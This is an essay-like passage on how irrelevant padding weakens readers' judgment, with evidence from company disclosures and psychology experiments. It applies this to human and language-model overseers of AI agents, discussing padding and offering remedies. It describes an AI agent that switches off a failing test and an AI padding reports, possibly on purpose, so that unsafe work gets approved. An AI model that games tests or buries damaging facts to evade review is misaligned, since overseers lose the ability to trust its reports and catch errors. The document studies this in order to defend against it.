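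If a file's one alarming fact is on page thirty, the first few pages are a poor sample of the rest. Klein and O'Brien say that future studies should vary how much the items differ and how much is at stake, and they expect people to gather more evidence when sentencing a criminal or investing for retirement. But even a reader with a serious decision could stop too soon if nothing in the early pages suggests that the later ones are different.

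Readers may not feel that anything is missing, either. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people an invented problem to decide. Some received all the information and others about half of it. Those with half assumed they had enough to decide properly. They could not know what the researchers had left out, but a person who skims a report puts herself in much the same position, and may judge whether she knows enough only by what she happened to read.

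### An avalanche of trivial information

Company reports are the best-documented case of readers facing more information than they can use. The US Supreme Court considered the problem in 1976, in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. TSC had asked its shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to National Industries. Northway, a shareholder, claimed that the document sent to shareholders left out important facts, including facts about how much control National already had over TSC.

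The Supreme Court had to decide when an omitted fact is "material", meaning important enough that leaving it out can break the law. A lower court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the fact important, but the Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would*. Justice Marshall warned that if the standard were too low, managers afraid of being sued might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

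This was a prediction about managers' incentives rather than a finding about readers, but it gives a reason managers might pad reports without wanting to mislead anyone. A manager may have to defend an omission in court but will probably never have to explain including a hundred pointless facts, so the safest report for the company can be a bad one for its shareholders.

US annual reports did become much longer. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. At 240 words a minute, the time needed to read one rose from about an hour and a half to nearly three and a half hours. Reports also became more repetitive and contained more standard wording. New disclosure requirements accounted for much of the growth, so managers' fear of liability, which Justice Marshall had warned about, wasn't the only cause.

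There is some evidence that investors miss things in these reports. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones. Companies that changed the wording substantially tended to have lower share returns afterwards, but prices hardly reacted when the reports came out. This looks more like overload than dilution. If investors had read the changes and given them too little weight, prices should have moved part of the way at once. The absence of a reaction suggests that few investors had noticed. (A change that seemed unimportant at the time could produce the same pattern, so the market's behaviour alone can't prove that nobody read it.)

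Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev measured padding more directly in *Bloated Disclosures*, a working paper first released in 2023. They had a language model summarize companies' discussions of their results and measured bloat as the proportion of text removed. The tone of the summaries explained the market's reaction better than the tone of the originals. Companies with more bloated reports also had share prices that reflected information less efficiently, and larger gaps in knowledge between investors.

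The model may drop a qualification that matters to a lender or a figure that only a specialist would use, so a shorter summary doesn't prove that the missing text was worthless. But this measure is at least meant to separate a report's content from its length, which a word count can't do.

A more basic limitation of field data is that complex companies need longer reports and are also harder to understand. Suppose a simple company needs 40 pages to describe its business, and investors take a day to understand the report. A company with subsidiaries in thirty countries needs 120 pages, and investors take three days. The longer report goes with the slower reaction, even though neither report contains an unnecessary sentence. Researchers can adjust for size, the number of business divisions and similar measures, but these capture only part of what makes a company hard to understand.

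It is harder to tell why a report is long when the company is in trouble. A company facing lawsuits has more to explain and more reason to hide things, so honest explanation and deliberate padding would both lengthen its report. Its share price would probably be volatile anyway. Even repetition is ambiguous, because a complicated company may have to mention the same debt under risks, financing and legal matters so that each part makes sense on its own.

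Studying changes in regulation partly avoids the problem, since a company doesn't choose when a new rule takes effect. Impink and colleagues (2021) used key words in companies' filings to measure how much text new rules had added, and studied financial analysts' forecasts. The forecasts agreed more closely when the analysts had more experience and more time, as one would expect if overload affects even professional readers. But new rules usually require information that somebody considers relevant, and they add the most text to the reports of companies with complicated affairs. To isolate the effect of padding, researchers would have to give readers the same facts about the same company with and without the unnecessary text, and record which pages they read.

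## What padding does to the reader of an AI report

The overseer of an AI system can be in a similar position to a shareholder with a 50,000-word annual report. After hours of work, the system may write a truthful report in which only one sentence gives a reason to stop. The rest is padding, true but irrelevant to the decision. It could lead the overseer to give that sentence too little weight or to miss it entirely.

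### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, reports that it switched off a failing test to finish a payment program. The overseer rates her concern from 0 to 100 and blocks the work if it reaches 50. Her starting impression is 10, with a weight of 1, and the sentence about the test has a value of 90 and a weight of 3. (All the numbers in this example are assumptions.) If she averages what she reads, her concern is:

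(1 × 10 + 3 × 90) / (1 + 3) = 280 / 4 = 70

She blocks the work. Now suppose the report also contains six harmless details, such as how long the job took and how many comments the agent tidied up. Each has a value of 10 and a weight of 0.5:

(280 + 6 × 0.5 × 10) / (4 + 6 × 0.5) = 310 / 7 = 44

She approves the work, although she has read the sentence about the test and could repeat it. Four harmless details would have left her concern at exactly 50, so the fifth is enough to change her decision. If the sentence had a greater weight of 6, the same six details would lower her concern from 79 to 58, and she would still block the work.

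This is dilution, and it happens even if she has all day to read. Overload begins when she is short of time. Six short details would hardly slow her down, but suppose every report in her queue has grown and she has started to skim, so her chance of noticing the sentence falls from 95% to 60%. If she misses it, her concern stays at 10, because nothing else in the report is alarming.

Padding harms a reader who follows Bayes' rule only through overload, which can make her miss the sentence about the test. If we treat the concern scale as the percentage probability that the work is unsafe, she starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the sentence about the test takes her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, it has a likelihood ratio of 21. Each harmless detail has a ratio of 1, so she stays at 70% however many she reads.

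| Chance that the overseer blocks the work | Short report | Padded report, enough time | Padded report, skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She averages | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| She uses Bayes' rule | 95% | 95% | 60% |

The zeros are too low because they rest on the assumption that all averaging readers react identically. If these readers' concern varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 28% of those who noticed the sentence in the padded report would still reach 50.

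Overload also makes it less reassuring when an overseer finds nothing alarming in a report. Suppose a sentence like the one about the test appears in every report on unsafe work and in one in 21 reports on safe work. If the overseer notices nothing alarming in a short report, she should lower the probability that the work is unsafe from 10% to about 0.6%. If she skims a padded report and notices nothing alarming, she should lower it only to about 4.4%. She approves the work in both cases, but her approval is more than seven times as likely to be a mistake when the report is padded.

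The evidence for overload is stronger than the evidence for dilution. Overload requires only that reading takes time and that the overseer has a limited amount of it. For dilution to occur, she must also give weight to details she could ignore, and the 796 people who repeated the grade task showed no sign of doing so. But jurors did show dilution in thin cases, and a report with a single alarming fact is that kind of case. If Tetlock and Boettger's result holds, an overseer who expects to defend her decision may be even more vulnerable.

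### Habit, training and intent

An AI system might pad its reports out of habit, because its training rewarded answers that look thorough, or because padding helps it get work approved. The reader sees the same text in each case, but the reason affects how common padding is likely to be and what she can infer from it.

There is a little evidence that language models habitually add unneeded things. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before they take effect. One developer said that language models tend to add things nobody will need. When this developer asks the people who submitted the code whether they meant to include such an addition, they often say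 no.

That is one person's account, and it concerns unnecessary code rather than unnecessary sentences. In the survey, 38% of respondents said that pull requests addressed something unimportant more often than before AI tools, and 25% said less often. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

In the same survey, however, 47% said that pull request descriptions lacked needed context less often than before, while only 20% said this happened more often. If AI tools are writing longer descriptions, some of the extra text is evidently useful, and an overseer who treated all of it as padding would throw away information she needs.

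The argument that training causes padding is mostly theoretical. Developers commonly train language models on ratings of their answers from people or other models. If the raters mistake length for thoroughness, the training will reward padding even though nobody wants it. A system that loses marks for omissions but not for trivia does best by including everything, which is similar to the incentive that worried Justice Marshall.

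The first step of this argument has some support. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which models that grade answers preferred longer ones. But a longer answer may also be more complete, so a preference for length need not produce irrelevant material. To establish the rest, researchers would have to compare a model's reports on the same work before and after such training, and have readers who don't know which is which mark the irrelevant sentences.

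None of these studies offers evidence of intent. Intent would be hard to establish from a single report, because every sentence in it may be true and a system that pads from habit could write the same thing. A pattern across many reports would be more informative, because a system that pads from habit should pad harmless and damaging reports about equally, while one that pads to hide something should pad the damaging ones more. Even then, work that went wrong may need a longer explanation, a problem researchers also face when they study companies in trouble.

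Padding is evidence of intent only if honest reports usually lack it. Suppose 20% of reports on safe work contain a lot of padding, compared with 60% of reports on unsafe work. Padding then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an overseer who starts with a 10% probability that the work is unsafe should raise it to 25%. If padding is habitual and appears in 90% of reports on safe work and 95% of reports on unsafe work, the ratio is only 1.06, and she should raise it only to 10.5%. Widespread harmless padding would therefore make deliberate padding hard to detect, even if deliberate padding is rare.

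### Reviewers with more to read

The best evidence on people who oversee AI output comes from software companies, where reviewers read AI-written code all day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

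Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

Together, these figures imply that of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on about 39 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people commented on about 65 of them and left 99 unreviewed. Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests grew much faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

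This looks much more like overload than dilution, because dilution can't happen when nobody reads the pull request. Approvals without comment are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Automated reviewers also commented on many more pull requests over the same period, so people may have had less to add.

He and colleagues also did not find that thinner review let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request took effect, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures are crude and miss some defects.

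These measures would also miss the failures that matter most to an overseer. Suppose one pull request in 1,000 contains a dangerous change, and reviewers' chance of catching it falls from 95% to 60%, as in the worked example. Dangerous changes would then get through in one pull request in 2,500, up from one in 20,000. That eightfold increase would still be far too small to show up in the share of changes that a company later undoes.

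The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also described a heavier load. The figures below compare the present with before AI-assisted coding and leave out people who reported no change.

| Experience of reviewers | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
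| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained pull request | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |

By these accounts, poorly explained pull requests and authors who can't explain their changes have both become more common. This can be consistent with the finding that descriptions now lack context less often, because the context may be there but take longer to find. Another possible explanation is that a model wrote a fluent description of the change, but the author can't answer questions about it. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves padding.

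AI output gives reviewers more to read, and the interviews suggest that it also makes it harder to decide how closely to read it. Reviewers used to decide this partly by who had written the code, and could go quickly through a careful colleague's work. One developer said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get, because nobody can tell how much of it the colleague checked.

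In the survey, 71% also said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions such as design and purpose. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a switched-off test is a low-level detail. A reviewer who leaves such details to automated tools relies on those tools to detect the switched-off test and flag it as serious.

These are self-reports, and about 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, so those with the most to complain about may have been more likely to respond. But developers elsewhere say similar things. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the reviewers surveyed reported more pull requests and low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers.

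### From more code to more padding

These studies concern the amount of AI-written code, and none of them gave people the same AI report with and without padding. A large pull request differs from a padded report because any line of code might contain a mistake, so a reviewer has good reason to read them all. A sentence about how long a job took can't contain a mistake that matters to the decision. The code studies therefore support the claim that too much AI output exhausts reviewers' attention, but they don't test whether irrelevant sentences make a reviewer respond less to a fact she has noticed.

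The claim that padding weakens an overseer's judgment rests on experiments in which people judged students, defendants and invented companies. An overseer differs from those participants in ways that could make dilution weaker or stronger. She may have learned that AI systems mention everything, so she has no reason to think a detail about file names is meant to qualify the sentence about the test. That should make her largely immune if dilution depends on readers assuming that whatever they are told is relevant. But if it depends on how closely the case matches her picture of dangerous work, a long list of tidy, competent steps could still make the agent seem trustworthy.

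The reader also has to decide whether to approve or block, while dilution experiments mostly measure small shifts in ratings. Many such shifts would not change her decision, but when the evidence is close to her threshold, a small shift is enough to change it.

To test the effect of padding directly, researchers could give overseers short and padded versions of the same reports, then ask those who approved unsafe work whether they remembered the decisive sentence. Some of the reports should describe safe work. If padding made overseers more lenient in general, they would raise fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct ones, and researchers who used only unsafe cases would mistake that leniency for a failure to weigh evidence.

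### When the overseer is a language model

At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review covered 84% of pull requests by the end, a larger share than human review. So the first reader of an AI system's work is often another AI system. A model can read a long report in seconds and doesn't get bored, so one might expect it to be safe from dilution and overload.

Early work in 2023 and 2024 tested models on mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. Three papers from 2026 use material closer to what an overseer reads, and two of them test newer models.

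Watanabe and colleagues asked models whether a medical case contained enough information for a decision. They built the cases from 15 scoring systems that doctors use. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

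An 80-year-old patient with heart failure has at least 2 points, so her case is decidable even if nobody has recorded her blood pressure. Another patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and nobody has recorded his age or whether he has had a stroke. His total could be from 1 to 4, so his case is undecidable. In each of 120 pairs, the model had to say which case was decidable.

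The researchers then added one irrelevant sentence, for example about a drug allergy, to the decidable case. These sentences averaged eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and a doctor had checked that none of them hinted at any item in the score. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got wrong, first without reasoning and then at its highest reasoning setting, where it works through the problem before answering.

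| Model | No reasoning, original | No reasoning, sentence added | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 47.5% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% | 55.8% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% | 54.2% | 10.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5% | 61.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% |

When models answered without reasoning, one irrelevant sentence raised their error rates by 12.5 to 24.2 percentage points. With reasoning, the increase was 0.8 to 10.8 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was one pair out of 120.

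When the researchers added the sentence to the *undecidable* case instead, errors fell by 3.3 to 15.8 points in all five models without reasoning. In both versions, the models became less likely to choose the case with the irrelevant sentence, so confusion alone doesn't explain the errors. This result is the closest of the three to dilution, because irrelevant text made the models treat sufficient evidence as insufficient.

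The models' task still differed from an overseer's. They had to choose one case from each pair, so a small preference for the tidier description could decide many answers, whereas an overseer judges one report at a time. Without reasoning, the models also had an error rate not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

Relevant additions had the opposite effect. When the researchers filled in one missing item but the case remained undecidable, the models became more likely to call it decidable. The added item raised errors by 3.3 to 14.2 points even at the highest reasoning settings. An AI report with many relevant but inconclusive facts might therefore lead a model to judge the evidence sufficient to approve the work, much as Oskamp's psychologists grew more confident with each chapter they read of Joseph Kidd's life.

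In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models evidence one piece at a time, as Albertazzi and colleagues did with people. They used 1,050 cases from medical journals, averaging 25.6 pieces of evidence each. After each piece, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and its first choice was final.

To test the effect of uninformative text, the researchers stopped at several points in each case and made two copies of the conversation. They repeated an earlier piece of evidence in one copy and added a remark about something like the sunny weather to the other. The model's next response differed between the two copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. In these comparisons, the model either chose a different diagnosis in each copy or chose a diagnosis in one and waited in the other.

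This result doesn't show whether the difference came from the weather or the repeated evidence, because there was no third copy without an addition. It also counts only differences, so it doesn't show whether irrelevant text made the models more or less cautious. In a separate control, Feng and colleagues changed only the letters that labelled the ten diagnoses, and the final outcome changed in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases. The control and the earlier result measure different things, but the control suggests that these models' answers change easily for many reasons besides irrelevant text.

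In the third paper, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) wanted to know how well models would serve people without lawyers, who often bury the important facts of their case in a long story. They gave three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) 100 multiple-choice questions from a set of law examinations. In one version they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before each question and the same number after it. In another they put two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the possible answers.

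Lou and Shin report that the filler generally lowered accuracy and changed the ranking of the three models. They call the experiment a primer and don't draw firm conclusions from it, which is right for a sample of 100 questions and three models from one company. They removed all line breaks so the models couldn't use the layout to find the question. Real reports usually have headings and paragraphs, which might make the decisive sentence easier to find.

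The test may have been too easy, because scenery has so little to do with law that a model should be able to ignore it. Lou and Shin expect irrelevant text on the same subject to do more harm, which would match Fein and Hilton's results with people. The padding in a coding agent's report would consist of file names, run times and completed steps, which look much more relevant to the work than scenery does to law.

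### Dilution or failed retrieval?

A model that gives the wrong answer after reading irrelevant text may have missed the decisive fact, or it may have found the fact and used it badly. Researchers call the first a retrieval failure. It is the closest equivalent to overload in a human reader, although a model doesn't run out of time in the same way.

Failed retrieval is a poor explanation for the medical pairs. The original cases averaged 41 tokens and the whole prompt about 140, so even a weak model should have easily found a patient's age after one more short sentence. Failed retrieval is more plausible for the legal questions, particularly when filler separated each sentence of the question from the next. Lou and Shin measured only whether the answers were right, so they can't tell which failure occurred.

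Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested retrieval separately by asking models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. They inserted thousands of tokens from unrelated essays after the evidence and before the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than with short texts.

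If a person could still repeat the fact, that would point to dilution rather than overload. But the cause in the model seems to be different from any in the human experiments. Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space. It fell even when they prevented the model from using the filler, so that only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. Blank space has no value to average in, doesn't make a case less typical and gives the reader nothing to interpret.

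This loss varied greatly between models. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 2.1 percentage points on the general-knowledge problems, Claude 3.5 lost between 39 and 68, and Gemini did slightly better on mathematics problems than it had without the blank tokens. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The finding that a model can recite a fact and still fail to use it is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages are.

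Another experiment resembles Kahneman and Tversky's sketch of Dick more than dilution. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked models questions either with no supporting text or with a passage that belonged to a different question. On science questions, the irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence from 85.1% to 71.4%, and GPT-4o's from 92.5% to 86.1%. The passage replaced the useful evidence, so there was no diagnostic text to dilute. The models' existing knowledge lost influence instead, much as people ignored the number of engineers in the group once they had read about Dick.

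GPT-3.5-turbo's lower confidence was partly justified, because its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%. On mathematics problems, its confidence rose slightly with an irrelevant passage, so irrelevant text did not consistently lower even this old model's confidence.

Models and people differ more clearly in how further thought affects them. Students who expected an interview thought in more complex ways about Robert and showed more dilution, while models that reasoned before answering the medical pairs were much less affected by the irrelevant sentence. But a model can get those pairs right by calculating the lowest and highest possible scores and checking whether both fall on the same side of the threshold, and an allergy doesn't affect that calculation. There is no such calculation for predicting Robert's grades or for deciding whether a switched-off test is an innocent shortcut.

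Feng and colleagues tested seven models with reasoning switched on in the diagnosis task, which has no simple rule either. Six became less accurate, and all seven chose a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose too early in 97.3% of cases, up from 24.6%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The researchers did not report whether reasoning changed the effect of the irrelevant remarks, so it is unclear whether reasoning would protect an overseer from padding when no scoring rule applies.

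In the same experiment, models also often failed to act on a diagnosis they had rated as probable, which is a separate problem from dilution and retrieval. In the cases still open when the evidence became sufficient, the models without reasoning gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, but they often kept waiting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models gave no diagnosis at all in roughly a third of all cases. A model overseer could likewise find the sentence about the switched-off test, rate the work as probably unsafe and still not block it. Researchers who test such an overseer with padded reports would need to record its actions as well as its stated concern.

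## Ways to protect the decisive fact

The overseer in the worked example can underweight the decisive fact or miss it. If she averages what she reads, six harmless details lower her concern about the switched-off test from 70 to 44, below her threshold of 50 for blocking the work, so she approves it. If she also has to skim, her chance of noticing the sentence about the test falls from 95% to 60%. Some remedies help the sentence keep its influence on her judgment and others make it easier to notice, but few do both.

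### Before she reads

The simplest remedy is a shorter report. Suppose a length limit leaves room for only two of the six harmless details. Her concern is then:

(280 + 2 × 0.5 × 10) / (4 + 2 × 0.5) = 290 / 5 = 58

She blocks the work. If the other reports in her queue are shorter too, she no longer has to skim.

Two experiments in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* support cutting irrelevant material. As irrelevant material increased, people became less accurate and took longer to answer. Their fast answers also got worse compared with their slow ones, which suggests that they were guessing more often. The theory behind the experiments predicted that the control condition would produce the fastest and most accurate answers, but it did not always do so. It is therefore less certain that removing every irrelevant item helps.

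A length limit doesn't tell the writer what to cut, so an agent can obey it by dropping the sentence about the test and keeping the running times. Sun and Li (2004), in *The Effects of Information Type and Thinking Purpose on Dilution Effect*, give some guidance on which details are most worth cutting. In their first experiment, with 78 people in Taiwan, irrelevant details affected judgments unless they were both untypical and of little use for judging people in general. This partly agrees with Fein and Hilton's finding that trivial facts do little harm. In a coding agent's report, it would then be better to cut a remark about its careful comments than one about the colour of a progress bar. However, each group in the experiment had only about 16 people, which is too few to be confident that any kind of detail is harmless.

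An organization could also require every report to open with a list of decisive facts, such as tests that the agent switched off or files that it deleted. The overseer will probably read the top of a report even when skimming, so this should help her notice the switched-off test. But it won't necessarily prevent dilution. Order doesn't matter under the averaging rule, so if she also reads the six harmless details, her concern still ends at 44.

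The wording of the list may also matter. *The effects of construal level on dilution effect* (Yang, 2017) varied whether people thought in abstract or concrete terms and whether the diagnostic information was abstract or concrete. When both were concrete, concrete irrelevant details caused no dilution. "The agent switched off the refund test" might therefore be diluted less by file names and running times than "the agent reduced test coverage" would be. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a single master's thesis whose first experiment only partly confirmed its predictions.

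If nothing happened under one of the headings, "nothing to report" is better than filler. In Siena, such messages led to far fewer resets than irrelevant clues did. Those messages had no bearing on who the thief was, but "Files deleted: none" is evidence that the work is safe, and the overseer should take it into account if she has reason to believe it. A long form full of such entries could itself become padding. If she gave six of them the same value and weight as the harmless details, her concern would fall to 44 again.

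### While she reads

In Kemmelmeier's sorting experiments, asking people to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones reduced dilution only when they also removed the irrelevant items. If the overseer is like these participants, her concern would still be 44 after she marked all six harmless details as irrelevant, but would return to 70 if she crossed them out. Kemmelmeier takes this result as support for a perceptual explanation, in which an item affects the impression as long as it remains part of what the person is judging. Crossing things out may also make people look again at what is left, so some of the benefit could come from extra attention to the diagnostic fact.

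However, she has to read every sentence before she can cross any out. With ten more reports waiting, this could leave her less time to notice the decisive fact in the next one. An assistant or a program could remove the padding for her, but she would then depend on that assistant or program to identify what is irrelevant.

Warning people that some of the material may be irrelevant takes almost no effort, but there is little reason to rely on it. The main evidence for warnings comes from *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, and Kemmelmeier's reanalysis cast doubt on it. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, a milder warning did not prevent dilution.

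People can also accept a warning without acting on it. *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making* (Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu, 2020) describes a 2015 study of working adults with hiring experience. They said they believed rumours about a candidate less than other information and were less likely to use them. But their judgments were the same whether they received a piece of information as a rumour or as a fact.

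Sun and Li's second experiment compared five instructions with no instruction, and only telling people to consider the opposite conclusion removed dilution. The other four told people to be unbiased, told them to expect to explain their judgment to someone else, or made them think about their own values or about the impression they would make. Sun and Li suggest that the opposite conclusion gave people a second reference point, which they could use to correct their first judgment. Expecting to explain a judgment unsurprisingly didn't help, since this kind of accountability made dilution worse in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

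The finding that considering the opposite removed dilution needs replication before anyone relies on it. When researchers test five instructions, one can easily appear to work by chance. The instruction may also have removed dilution only by making people who saw just the diagnostic facts less extreme in their judgments.

The timing probably matters too. If the overseer considers the opposite while her concern is 70, she will look for reasons to think the work is safe, and the padding contains plenty. If she does so when she is about to approve the work, she will look for reasons to think it is unsafe, and the switched-off test is the obvious one. A prompt at that point might also get her to go back to a report she has only skimmed.

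### When she decides

The overseer could rate the key fact before she reads anything else. If she wrote down 70, she would need a reason to lower it to 44 later, and it would be hard to argue that tidy comments make a switched-off test safer. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. In LaBella and Koehler's experiment, people who revised their beliefs step by step largely ignored neutral evidence. But Albertazzi and colleagues had participants state a belief in every round, and many still went back to 50%. Those participants didn't have to give a reason for changing their answers, and requiring a reason is so far only a proposal.

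A recorded view can also become too hard to change. Oskamp's judges became less willing to revise their answers as they read more about Joseph Kidd. Suppose an overseer has recorded a 70% probability that the work is unsafe, and later in the report she reads that the test covered a feature the company had already withdrawn. If this explanation is seven times as likely when the work is safe as when it is unsafe, she should lower her probability to 25%. If she defended her first number, she would block work she ought to approve.

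Dalal and colleagues recommend planning prompts, which make people settle in advance how they will decide. A threshold is one such plan, but it has to apply to the decisive fact. The overseer already had a threshold of 50 for her overall concern, and the padding lowered her concern below it. A rule to block any work in which the agent switched off a failing test, whatever else the report contains, would protect her better. It would also cause some false alarms. With the figures from the earlier example, if she noticed every such sentence in 1,000 reports, she would block all 100 unsafe pieces of work and about 43 of the 900 safe ones.

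This is a simple case of what psychologists call mechanical combination, in which a formula turns the facts into a prediction or decision. Facts left out of the formula have no weight, so the result in the worked example stays at 70 however many harmless details the report contains.

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) compared people's predictions with the even simpler rule of predicting that each student would repeat their previous grade average. In their first study, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They knew the student's previous grade average and that it was the best statistical predictor of grades at their university. Most also made a prediction for a student they had not interviewed. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 after an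 interview and 0.61 without one. The simple rule gave a correlation of 0.65.

For some participants, the interviewee secretly gave random answers in the second half of the interview. These participants rated the interview as just as useful as the others did, and their predictions were no less accurate.

These figures come from only seven semester averages, earned by five students, so they support the rule less strongly than they seem to. In the second study, interviews made almost no difference to accuracy, although the loss of accuracy was still statistically reliable when the researchers combined the two studies. The rule would also have done less well in the second study, because the earlier and later averages listed for that study correlate at only about 0.37.

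A lower correlation is also not quite the same as dilution. If the interviews had moved every prediction the same fraction of the way towards the average, the correlation would not have changed. The interviews must have affected some predictions differently from others, perhaps because interviewers read different meanings into what they heard.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) combined the results of many studies of hiring and university admissions. Formulas predicted better than people's overall impressions of the same kind of data, even when those people were experts who knew the job and the organization. Formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, according to the summary on Decision Science News. Ignoring irrelevant facts accounts for only part of the improvement, because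 formulas have other advantages, such as treating identical cases identically.

The exact weights may matter less than the choice of facts. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan found that formulas with random weights could predict better than experts, as long as each weight had the right sign. Kausel and Jackson (2020) call the study a classic and say its finding may surprise many people who select staff.

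But a formula that learns its weights from past decisions can also learn people's mistakes. Dalal and colleagues give the example of Amazon's résumé-screening system, which was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and learned to favor male candidates. If an organization trained a formula on its overseers' past approvals, and those overseers had been more lenient with padded reports, the formula would count padding as a sign of safe work.

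People may also refuse to give up information that doesn't help them. In Dana and colleagues' third study, participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview. Fath (2020) uses "blinding" to mean deliberately restricting what one sees in order to judge more accurately, and studies how much people like the idea.

A formula can only use the facts that someone enters. If the overseer skims past the sentence about the test, the formula will return 10, based on her starting impression alone. So it needs to be combined with a remedy that helps her notice the fact. The table shows what each remedy could do for her and where the evidence about it comes from.

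| Remedy | Does the fact keep its weight? | Is the fact easier to notice? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less irrelevant text | Yes | Yes | People and models, though length limits are a proposal |
| Decisive facts at the top | Not on its own | Yes | Proposal |
| "Nothing to report" instead of filler | Better than with filler | Probably | People, in a detective story |
| Sorting items but leaving them in place | No | Only if she reads every item | People |
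| Crossing out irrelevant items | Yes | Only if she reads every item | People |
| A warning | Doubtful | No | People, with conflicting results |
| Considering the opposite | Possibly | Only if she rereads the report | People, in one experiment |
| Recording a view of the key fact first | Possibly | No | Related tasks with people, but a proposal in this form |
| A fixed rule or formula | Yes | No | People, mainly in hiring and admissions |
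| Reasoning before answering | Yes, in simple medical cases | Unclear | Models |

### Who decides what is irrelevant

The main objection to these methods is that whoever decides which facts are irrelevant may decide wrongly. Suppose a set of tests that normally takes ten minutes finishes in four seconds because it never really ran. A report that left out running times as irrelevant would hide the problem.

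The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed a similar difficulty in 1954. A formula might accurately predict how often a man goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can do better. Meehl answered that if people were good at spotting such exceptions, their predictions would be more accurate than the formula's, and usually they aren't. Dana and colleagues point out that this answer treats all errors as equally important. Someone who spots one disastrous exception may do more good than harm, even if she predicts ordinary cases slightly worse. An overseer trying to prevent rare but serious failures is in this position.

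But Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can tell real exceptions from false ones. They describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying calm although she had arrived 25 minutes late. She had the wrong starting time and thought she was five minutes early, so her calm was not evidence of composure under pressure.

A short report may leave out the decisive fact, so whether it is worth the risk depends on how reliably the writer includes that fact. The padded report always contains the decisive sentence, but a skimming overseer notices it only 60% of the time. In a short report, she notices it 95% of the time if it is there. The short report gives her a better chance of seeing the fact if the writer includes it more than 63% of the time (0.60 / 0.95). If she has time to read everything and easily ignores padding, the short report loses this advantage, and any omission leaves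 her worse off than she would be with the padded report.

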